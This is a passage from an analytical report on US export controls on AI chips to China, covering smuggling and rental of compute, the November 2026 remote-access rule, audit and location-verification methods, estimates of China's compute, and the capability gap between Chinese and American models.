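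Nvidia has since said that it identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips after visiting more warehouses, but it hasn't said how many it found there. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia told officials it had visited said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed is under investigation in the United States and denies smuggling. Epoch AI published its estimate before Nvidia's statement, so if Nvidia is right, the estimate based on known cases should be closer to 430,000 H100e.

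Grunewald also cites a report that Chinese companies moved about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China with the help of a Megaspeed executive. The report relies on two unnamed sources, and some of the chips may be among those Megaspeed bought. If Epoch AI's cases include none of these chips, adding them would more than double its count of documented chips.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. They allege that $2.5 billion of servers went to a company in Southeast Asia and that most then went on to China. In the indictment, they specifically trace only $510 million of these servers to China, in April and May 2025. Grunewald points out that the Bangkok firm reportedly involved would have needed over 100 megawatts to run the servers, and Thailand has only a few hundred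 megawatts of data centres. That makes the allegation more plausible, but the charges are still unproven. In Singapore, the chief executive of Aperia, a cloud company, has pleaded not guilty to separate charges.

Jensen Huang, who has now returned as Nvidia's chief executive, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", which NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling. He also testified that Megaspeed hadn't wanted Nvidia to look into some of its chips, and that Nvidia put the company on a "no-sell" list in June 2025.

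Huang still maintained that Nvidia had followed the export rules, as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them to China. What Nvidia thought matters legally. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that Nvidia and server makers aren't liable for what happens after a distributor resells their products unless they know the reseller intends to divert them, though they can't escape liability by ignoring warning signs.

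The testimony makes clear whether Nvidia accepts that smuggling happens, but not how many chips are smuggled. It also does not resolve the Megaspeed case. In November Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, but in December he said Nvidia was still investigating.

### Renting chips abroad

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, listed remote access alongside smuggling as a way around export controls (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The law has treated the two very differently. BIS concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

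A Malaysian company could buy H100s for a data centre in Malaysia and rent them to Alibaba. Alibaba generally couldn't own the chips itself without a licence, because of the 2023 headquarters test. According to Nanos and colleagues, Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

How much they rent is even less certain than how much they smuggle, because a legal rental leaves no indictment. Three ways of putting a number on it for the end of 2025 give results that differ far more than tenfold:

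| What is counted | H100e | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that Nvidia's first audit found at Megaspeed | 86,000–190,000 | Covers only one company, and some customers may not be Chinese |
| Grunewald's share for smuggled and rented chips, minus Epoch AI's smuggling estimate | about 320,000–490,000 | Depends on the smuggling estimate |
| All compute outside the United States and China | about 3.6 million | Mostly serves other customers, and leaves out rentals in the United States |

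The range for Megaspeed depends on whether its chips were mostly H100s or as new as the missing ones. The middle row comes from Grunewald's estimate that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's compute. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e from legal imports and its own factories. If "almost half" means 45 to 49 percent, smuggled and rented chips came to 980,000 to 1.15 million H100e. Subtracting 660,000 for smuggled chips leaves the table's range for rented ones. With Epoch AI's lowest figure for smuggling, 290,000, the range for rented chips would be 690,000 to 860,000. The last row is 18 percent of the world's 20 million H100e.

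A more careful estimate would still depend on which chips it counts. A data centre may announce a contract with a Chinese tenant two years before all its chips are running. A cloud company can rent the same chip to a Chinese developer and a Brazilian bank on the same day. Chips that ByteDance rents to choose videos for users in Europe add to Chinese companies' compute but don't help them train language models. An estimate based on contracts for all purposes could therefore be many times higher than one that counts only the chips Chinese developers are using for training.

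### The rule of November 2026

The US government began restricting these rentals on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The rule restricts rentals by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to an overseas data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

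"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. About 214 B300s are enough, so three racks of 72 would exceed it, while a data centre could provide over 5,000 H20s before reaching it. The limit is low for frontier training. At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s would perform about 10²⁵ operations in a year, around one percent of the estimate for training GPT-6 Astra.

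A provider can't stay below the limit by splitting a customer's chips between linked sites. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the compute in "linked data centres", which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. Two sites with 500 H100s each would have a TPP of 7.9 million apiece, which is below the limit, but if they are linked, their combined 15.8 million exceeds it. A Chinese company could still rent from several unconnected providers. Chips spread out this way are of little use for a single large training run, but they work well for serving a model to users.

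The rule applies the same kind of headquarters test to a data centre's customers, so a Singapore subsidiary of Tencent counts as Chinese. Data centres must also investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries indirectly owns or controls a customer. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, because BIS doesn't consider them the same kind of security threat.

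The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is separate and doesn't depend on who the data centre's customers are. The table applies both parts of the rule to some hypothetical orders, assuming that no other restriction applies:

| Order | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A Malaysian company buys 100 H100s for local customers in Malaysia | Yes | Malaysia is on the country list |
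| Microsoft buys 10,000 H100s for a data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, but the exporter must report the sale | American headquarters |
| Microsoft buys H100s for the same data centre and will rent 1,000 to Tencent | Yes | Significant compute for a Chinese company |
| A German company buys 500 H100s to rent to Alibaba from Germany | No | TPP of 7.9 million |
| The German company links that site to another with 500 H100s for Alibaba | Yes | Combined TPP of 15.8 million |

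The end-use control also covers later changes in who uses the chips. If the German company bought its chips for local customers and switched them to Alibaba a year later, the licence requirement could still apply. Putting American chips in a foreign server doesn't exempt them either, because exporters can't rely on the de minimis rule.

Data centres that were already providing significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters less to operators that already have all the American chips they want. Morrison Foerster describes BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, so a court might disagree with BIS about past contracts. The rule is still open for comment until 19 January 2027, and companies that want changes will probably target the threshold and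 the definition of linked sites.

BIS can also pressure governments. If a country tolerates evasion, the United States may restrict imports from it, require more licences or downgrade its status in the export control system. The US commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five.

### First effects on suppliers and data centres

Suppliers seem to have reacted within days. Nanos and colleagues cite a Korean report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they can't deliver servers already on order. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have paused loans for related projects.

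These reports are second-hand and cover only about two weeks, so some of the halts may end once companies get licences or understand the rule better. But they suggest that the rule affects more than Chinese tenants. A Malaysian company with no Chinese customers also has to wait for a licence, while its American competitor in Malaysia doesn't. Nvidia loses little by being cautious, because it can sell the servers elsewhere.

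Chinese companies may lose less compute than these reports imply. They can keep using existing rentals until the February deadline, and perhaps afterwards if the operator gets a licence or accepts the risk. The end-use control also doesn't cover data centres in the United States, because selling them chips involves no export.

### What enforcement can detect

BIS has limited means to check any of this. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in the 2027 fiscal year, less than a fifth of the value of the servers in the Super Micro case alone. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favour methods that exporters or outside auditors can carry out. They rate ten, of which these seven show the main differences:

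| Method | Rated effectiveness | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Missing chips | Staged equipment |
| Video inspection | Medium | Missing chips, at lower cost | Faked or manipulated video |
| Asking for randomly chosen chips back | High | Chips that the buyer no longer has | Who uses the chips remotely |
| Location check by signal delay | High | Running chips that are too far from where they should be | Chips in transit or storage |
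| Customer checks before a sale | Medium | Hidden owners and suspicious buyers | Anything that happens after the sale |
| Checks of export documents | Low | Direct sales to forbidden customers | Forged papers and later resale |
| Audits of cloud capacity | Medium | Customers renting more than the rule allows | Smuggled chips |

An audit can find large losses without checking every chip. If 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips were missing, auditors who checked ten randomly chosen serial numbers would have only about a 1 percent chance (0.63¹⁰) of finding all ten chips present. If only 1 percent of the chips were missing, they would have to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

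Checking serial numbers works only if the auditors have a complete list, choose which ones to check themselves and confirm that the chips are real. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that inspectors saw non-working replicas with copied labels. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment runs and examining labels for signs of tampering.

A location check would make replicas much less useful, because the chip itself has to respond. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds is within about 500 kilometres of it. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

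A slow response proves much less, because a busy network can delay a message from a nearby chip. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, in a warehouse or switched off. Location checks are therefore most useful for clearing most chips cheaply, so that inspectors can visit the rest. They also work only when the chips are online, and they can't show who is renting them.

Nvidia has introduced a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, which Huang described to the Senate as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone. An outside auditor would make the results more credible, since Nvidia earns money from the customers it checks. BIS does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

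For rented chips, auditors would need to compare a cloud company's billing and allocation records with the 12 million limit and find out who owns each large customer. Customer checks are important because an audit can show that a small Singapore firm is using 2,000 H100s but may not show that the firm is working for someone in China. A mismatch between a customer's business and its order is a useful warning, so a property company that rents 2,000 H100s, for example, should have to explain what they are for.

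### Two bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, so it could restrict a rental even if the data centre already had all the chips it needed. Under the November rule, BIS can restrict rentals only by threatening future exports. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and Nanos and colleagues still called it forthcoming on 4 December.

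The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, and companies to report signs of diversion. It has been before Congress since 2025 and doesn't seem to have become law either. Techkoll counts two other acts on chip exports to China in the defence bill that includes the MATCH Act. If either bill is one of those two, it could pass with the defence bill.

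The Chip Security Act would help most with future exports. Owners of chips already in China could keep them offline or ignore requests for their location, so the law would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably delivered.

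## Judging what limited compute has done to Chinese AI models

Smuggled and rented chips provide about half of the compute available to Chinese companies, so counting only legal sales and Chinese production would greatly understate their compute. A full count also helps show whether Chinese models trail American ones because of a chip shortage.

### Adding up the four sources

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives these estimates for roughly the end of 2025:

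| Source | H100e | 90% range | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | How many early A100s went to China |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Converting their speed to H100e |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Undetected smuggling |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Cloud companies don't publish their customers |
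| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

At that time, all of China had only 1.6 times as much compute as OpenAI, which used about 1.74 million H100e.

The range for the total is probably too wide. It is close to the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends, which would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the range is about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The central figure is also open to dispute. Using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 and the 320,000 to 490,000 rented H100e derived from Grunewald's figures would give a total of 2.3 to 2.5 million.

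Rented compute is the hardest part to estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million of the 16 million H100e at American cloud providers. Rented chips seem useful for large training runs even when the data centre is far from China, because the chips exchange data with one another inside the data centre and the developer only has to send instructions and collect results. ChinaTalk doubts that they are much use because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but Chinese limits on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

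Two other figures offer a rough check. A companion article by ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for training and for serving their users, and also reached 2.8 million, though with a lot of guesswork. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official Chinese figure of 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second for June 2025, equal to about 800,000 H100s. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 quintillion for the end of the year. If that is also a 16-bit figure, it equals 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for all chips inside China. But a doubling in six months is suspiciously fast, and the research firm IDC had expected only 1,037 quintillion by then.

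### Why published shares run from 5 to 15 percent

Most of the disagreement about China's share of world compute comes from what each source counts. The table divides ChinaTalk's figures by the world's 20 million H100e:

| What is counted | H100e | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, low ends of the ranges | 0.96 million | 5% |
| Legal imports and Chinese-made chips, central estimates | 1.36 million | 7% |
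| All chips inside China, including smuggled ones | 1.82 million | 9% |
| All chips that Chinese companies can use, including rented ones | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's count of chips by owner leaves out smuggled and rented chips, so it belongs near the top of this table. Its separate estimate of about 10 percent, based on customs data, counts chips by location and fits the third row. Tao attributes to Epoch AI a figure of about 15 percent, which probably comes from a list of known AI clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI data of this kind and treated the Chinese numbers as a lower bound, because the list covers only systems that researchers could verify.

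The chips' actual performance matters less than these choices. If Huawei's 910C delivers 60 percent of an H100's speed, as DeepSeek's researchers found, instead of its rated 77 percent, China loses about 110,000 H100e, or half a percentage point.

China's share of the world's AI compute probably fell in 2026. Huawei and other Chinese designers should add about 1.1 million H100e this year, and licensed H200s should add about another 40,000. Smuggling at its 2025 rate would add 480,000. That would bring the total inside China to 3.4 million H100e, or 6.5 percent of a world total of roughly 53 million. To keep a 14 percent share with rentals included, Chinese companies would have to rent about 4 million H100e, four times ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025.

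### Horinger, and how much China can put in one place

A national total doesn't show how much compute one developer can use for one training run. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that it has 81,000 H100e (90 percent range 36,000 to 141,000), about 7 percent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2.

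The estimate comes from satellite images. The size and number of cooling units on a roof show how much heat a building can get rid of, and therefore how much power its servers can draw. The estimate leaves out one of the campus's three zones, which had too little cooling for AI chips. In the other two, vapour above the cooling towers and the coloured blurs that moving fans leave in an image were among the signs that buildings were operating. The estimate assumes that each working building holds the chips Huawei was selling about four months before it opened, mostly 910Cs. The range is so wide because nobody outside can see the racks.

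Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the servers' power at 170 megawatts and the capital cost at $6.4 billion. Per H100 equivalent of rated compute, that is about 2,100 watts, compared with about 830 for Nvidia's B200s, and about $79,000, compared with about $50,000 at Amazon's site in Indiana. China has plenty of electricity, so the extra power use mainly adds expense.

Horinger is still large enough for a major training run. At 40 percent utilisation, which would be high for Huawei chips, it could perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. That is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models and about a quarter of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But a single developer would need the whole campus to reach that figure, and the campus probably serves many customers.

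Other Chinese sites don't change this assessment much so far. Cottier and Bye think only two, in Ulanqab and Wuhu, are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, and at 0.5 H100e each, they would make another site of Horinger's size. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek's Ulanqab pivot taps China's energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) describes a campus in Ulanqab with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Using all of that power at Horinger's efficiency would take about 950,000 H100e, more than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

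### What DeepSeek proved in 2025

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer that grew out of a hedge fund, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a version that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the first export rule. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips, so the run lasted about 57 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it cost $5.6 million.

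The claim is believable. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each token through only a small part of its network. It has 671 billion parameters, or weights, but uses 37 billion per token. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

H800s running at their 16-bit peak could have performed about 10²⁵ operations in 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek needed a third of that, which is an ordinary level of utilisation, or a rather low one given that DeepSeek did much of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic.

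But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run. It excludes earlier experiments, data, salaries and the price of the chips, which would have been about $60 million for this cluster alone at $30,000 per chip. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, which also excludes the experiments behind it.

Opponents of export controls took R1 as proof that the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had come close to OpenAI's best public model for very little money. On the capability index discussed below, R1 scored 139, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September 2024 (137) and its o1 of December 2024 (143). Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained on chips that Washington had carelessly left uncontrolled until October 2023. They also quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips,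 not money.

The supporters have the stronger argument, though it doesn't show that the later rules worked. DeepSeek's engineers succeeded with 2,048 H800s at a time when Chinese companies had legally bought about 116,000 of them, so their success is very weak evidence of how well good engineers would do without a supply of such chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests by estimating a difficulty D and a slope s for each test and a capability C for each model:

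expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent, and a test with a steep slope separates similar models well. This method improves on a plain average, which counts a hard test that few models pass the same as an easy one that nearly all pass.

Estimates of the gap in 2026 vary wildly:

| Date | Source of the estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
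| January | Artificial Analysis | 4 points |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6%, down from 9% in May |
| July | scaling01, from the Epoch index | 4.4–5.3 months |
| July | scaling01, from Artificial Analysis | 1.2–1.6 months |
| October | China Daily | about 3% |
| December | Artificial Analysis, new version | 18 points |

The Bloomberg figures are from ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and the October figure is from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. Both July figures are for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that short coding and agent tasks make up over half of the Artificial Analysis index. Kimi K3 is very good at those tasks and weaker elsewhere. It tied with the best American model at writing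 efficient programs for AI chips, but did worse on hard mathematics than a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

The gap was also much larger on a test that Moonshot couldn't prepare for as easily. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent on cyberattack tasks run by American and British government testers, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

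All these lags measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese one is now. scaling01 also estimates that Chinese developers will take 8 to 11 months to match the best American model, Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026. This estimate is longer than the lags because American progress has sped up. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, but by 8 index points. By Epoch AI's measure, the frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year from late 2024, and at that speed 8 points would take seven months. The gap in ability can therefore grow even while the lag in months stays the same.

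Over the summer, many analysts thought Chinese and Western AI models were nearly even. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated them at parity in August but judged that the West dominated in chips and cloud computing. In *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), analysts said the gap could shrink to weeks.

By December the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis and the best American one, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65. Part of this change comes from a revision of the index in late October, which added harder engineering and research tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that the top Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. But the gap kept growing after the revision, from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, according to Huxiu's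 *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

So about 6 of the 18 points are a real widening of the gap within a few weeks. The other 12 or so combine the effect of the new test with any change since January, and the two can't be separated. Even the 6 points may partly reflect timing, since American companies released several models in November and the next Chinese models may recover some ground.

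### Chinese training runs were small

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute run to the end of 2025:

| Model | Developer | Release | Operations | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |
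| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |

GPT-5 used about 14 times as much compute as Alibaba's July model and Grok 4 about 100 times as much, for leads of 5 and 2 points. (The estimates for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are speculative.)

The small size of Chinese training runs is hard to explain as a simple chip shortage caused by export controls. Training Kimi K2 Thinking would have occupied about 1,400 H100s for 90 days, less than a thousandth of the compute inside China. A run the size of GPT-5's would have needed about 21,000 H100s. Alibaba or ByteDance could surely have found that many if they had been willing to use them for nothing else.

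The shortage probably affects models in less direct ways. Experiments need far more compute than the final training run, and a growing share goes to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from trial answers. A larger model also needs more compute every time someone uses it. A company short of chips therefore has good reason to keep its models small even when it could train a big one. Moonshot evidently decided to accept the extra demand for compute, because Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4.

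### Which chips the developers used

DeepSeek reported training V3 on H800s, and Moonshot reported the same for Kimi K2. Alibaba doesn't say which chips it used for its leading Qwen models. A company that trained on smuggled chips is unlikely to disclose it, so public statements are least informative about the cases that matter most for export controls.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. DeepSeek's experience in 2025 supports this. Patel and colleagues report that using Huawei chips delayed the company's next model, and that it still ran most of its services on Western hardware.

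Training AI models on Chinese chips is possible. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained a 718-billion-parameter model on 6,000 of its own processors. Zhipu, a Beijing developer also called Z.ai, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator entirely on Huawei hardware. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* found in October 2025 that Chinese chips were already running popular models and beginning to train some.

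The most ambitious claim comes from Meituan, a food delivery company, which says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* raises the question of whether this is technically plausible. That many accelerators could easily supply the compute. If each delivered 60 percent of an H100's performance and utilisation was only 10 percent, they could train Kimi K2 Thinking, which also has about a trillion parameters, in about 16 days. The difficult part is keeping so many chips working together without constant failures. A company that needs so many chips for such a run may also be getting very little performance from each one.

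No model near the top of the rankings is known to have been trained only on Chinese chips. If one appears in 2027, it would be much better evidence of independence from Nvidia than announcements about clusters.

### Complaints, rationing and prices

Chinese developers have often said that they lack compute. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek admitted that the model had less world knowledge than its leading rivals because it was trained with less compute. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers took up most of the team's resources, while OpenAI could put huge amounts of compute into research. Companies that want permission to import chips have a reason to complain, but DeepSeek's admission is more convincing because the company was telling customers about a flaw in its own product.

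Chinese companies have also turned customers away. DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments from developers for almost three weeks in February 2025 because it was short of servers, and Zhipu limited daily sales of its coding subscription in January 2026. These cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because rationing happens when demand outgrows a company's chips, which can happen to a very successful company in any country. Anthropic tightened its usage limits in March even though it had many times as much compute.

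Price comparisons between Chinese and American models seem to conflict. A September report from Mozilla found Chinese open-weight models far cheaper to use than American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By December, Huxiu reports, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on the Artificial Analysis test and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57. Both findings can be true because the cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens, and a weaker model may need many more tokens to finish a hard task. A high cost per task could come from scarce chips, but it could equally come from a model that is inefficient at long tasks.

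### Other explanations for the gap

Lower revenue could also explain why Chinese AI companies have less compute than their American rivals. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 percent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their revenue comes from apps, access to models, work for companies and governments, licence fees, and indirectly from cloud services and advertising. If spending on compute followed revenue, Chinese companies would have far fewer chips than their American rivals even without export controls.

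This explanation works well for start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu, but not for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, which make large profits from other businesses and have ordered far more Nvidia cards than they can get. Revenue also depends partly on compute. Zhipu, for example, earns less when it limits subscriptions because it has too few chips.

American developers may also be pulling ahead because they use their own models for research. 祁 thinks this could matter more than chips from now on, and cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Using models this way would help explain why the gap widened suddenly in late 2026 even though China's supply of chips hadn't suddenly changed. But research by AI agents also takes a lot of compute, so a shortage of chips is a bigger disadvantage than it used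 to be.

### Why the gap isn't larger

Chinese developers have done remarkably well to stay within a year of the frontier with perhaps a seventh of the world's compute, spread over many companies. Chips bought before the rules took effect explain part of their early success. The A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought legally equal about 217,000 H100s in computing power, and DeepSeek's V3 needed less than one percent of that. These chips can't explain much of what happened in 2026, when they were a small and ageing part of China's stock.

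Efficient methods explain more. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of 18. The real saving is smaller, because a conventional model of equal quality would need fewer than 671 billion parameters. Alibaba's July model also scored well above OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with about the same training compute. A shortage of chips gave Chinese engineers a strong reason to look for such savings, so export controls may have caused some of the progress that made the controls less effective. But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies can use them too.

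Some of this apparent efficiency may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of another company's stronger model and so gets some of the benefit of that company's compute. According to 祁, Anthropic said in February 2026 that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic reported a larger campaign in September.

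Sixteen million exchanges would add little to the trillions of tokens in a model's main training, but they would be a lot for the later stage, in which a model learns to reason and use tools. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for one such step in training R1. The accusation comes from a competitor, the companies haven't confirmed the details, and nobody outside them knows how much the exchanges helped. scaling01 found that Chinese developers began improving faster than American ones between August and October 2025, which might mark the start of large-scale distillation or just show that catching up is easier than leading.

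If Chinese progress has depended heavily on distillation, it should slow as American companies get better at blocking distillation. The weak Chinese scores in late 2026 are consistent with this, but tighter chip supply or faster American research could explain them just as well.

### The missing comparison

Every estimate of the effect of export controls depends on a guess about what China would look like if it had had free access to Nvidia's chips after 2022. A rough calculation at least shows what sizes of effect are plausible.

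Before the rule of October 2023, Nvidia said that China and a few other restricted markets provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. Suppose that without controls Chinese companies would have had a fifth of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or 4 million H100e. They actually had 2.8 million with rented chips or 1.8 million without. Since training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, a shortfall by a factor r puts a developer behind by

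months = 12 × ln(r) / ln(5)

which gives about 3 months if rented chips are as good as owned ones (r = 1.4) and 6 months if they are useless (r = 2.2). The average lag was seven months. So limited compute could explain less than half of it or nearly all of it, and the answer depends mostly on the rentals that nobody can count.

The same formula predicts that the effect will grow. If China's share has fallen to 6.5 percent, not counting rentals, the shortfall is threefold and the delay is about 8 months. The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would use extra chips as American ones do, and that a delay in compute causes an equal delay in capability. Both assumptions are doubtful, and the second probably exaggerates the effect, because developers can copy methods that others have already found.

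Comparisons with other countries suggest that access to chips is not enough on its own. Mistral, the leading French developer, could buy any Nvidia chip it could afford, but its Medium 3 model of May 2025 scored 135 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139 of the Qwen model that Alibaba had released a week earlier. Chinese developers have more engineers and more funding than Mistral, and those advantages might have brought them closer to the Americans if they had also had the chips.

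Comparing Chinese companies with one another could be more informative. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s this year, while Zhipu, which is on the US Entity List, can't legally get any. If ByteDance's and Tencent's models improve much faster than Zhipu's in 2027, lack of compute will look like a more important cause of slow progress. But ByteDance and Tencent are also far richer than Zhipu, so comparing each company's progress before and after its chips arrived would be better still.

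## Weighing the costs of export controls against their effects

Limited compute may have set Chinese AI developers back by three to eight months. Export controls have also cost American and allied chip companies sales, and Chinese retaliation has hurt carmakers and other companies with no stake in the dispute over AI.

### Lost sales at Nvidia and the toolmakers

A first estimate of Nvidia's possible loss from export controls is about $49 billion to $65 billion in revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026. Nvidia's revenue that year was $215.9 billion, about 90 percent of it (roughly $194 billion) from data centres, according to O'Byrne's *But China?* (2026). China and a few other restricted markets once provided 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. The lower estimate assumes they would still have provided a fifth of the total (194 × 0.2 / 0.8), and the higher one assumes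 a quarter.

Nvidia couldn't have earned most of that money, because it was short of HBM and packaging and could sell nearly all its chips elsewhere. Its clearest losses came when a rule changed without warning. The H20 ban of April 2025 led to a $4.5 billion charge, about a third of what Nvidia had spent on research the year before. But Nvidia's revenue grew 65 percent that fiscal year, so the ban probably didn't hold back its research.

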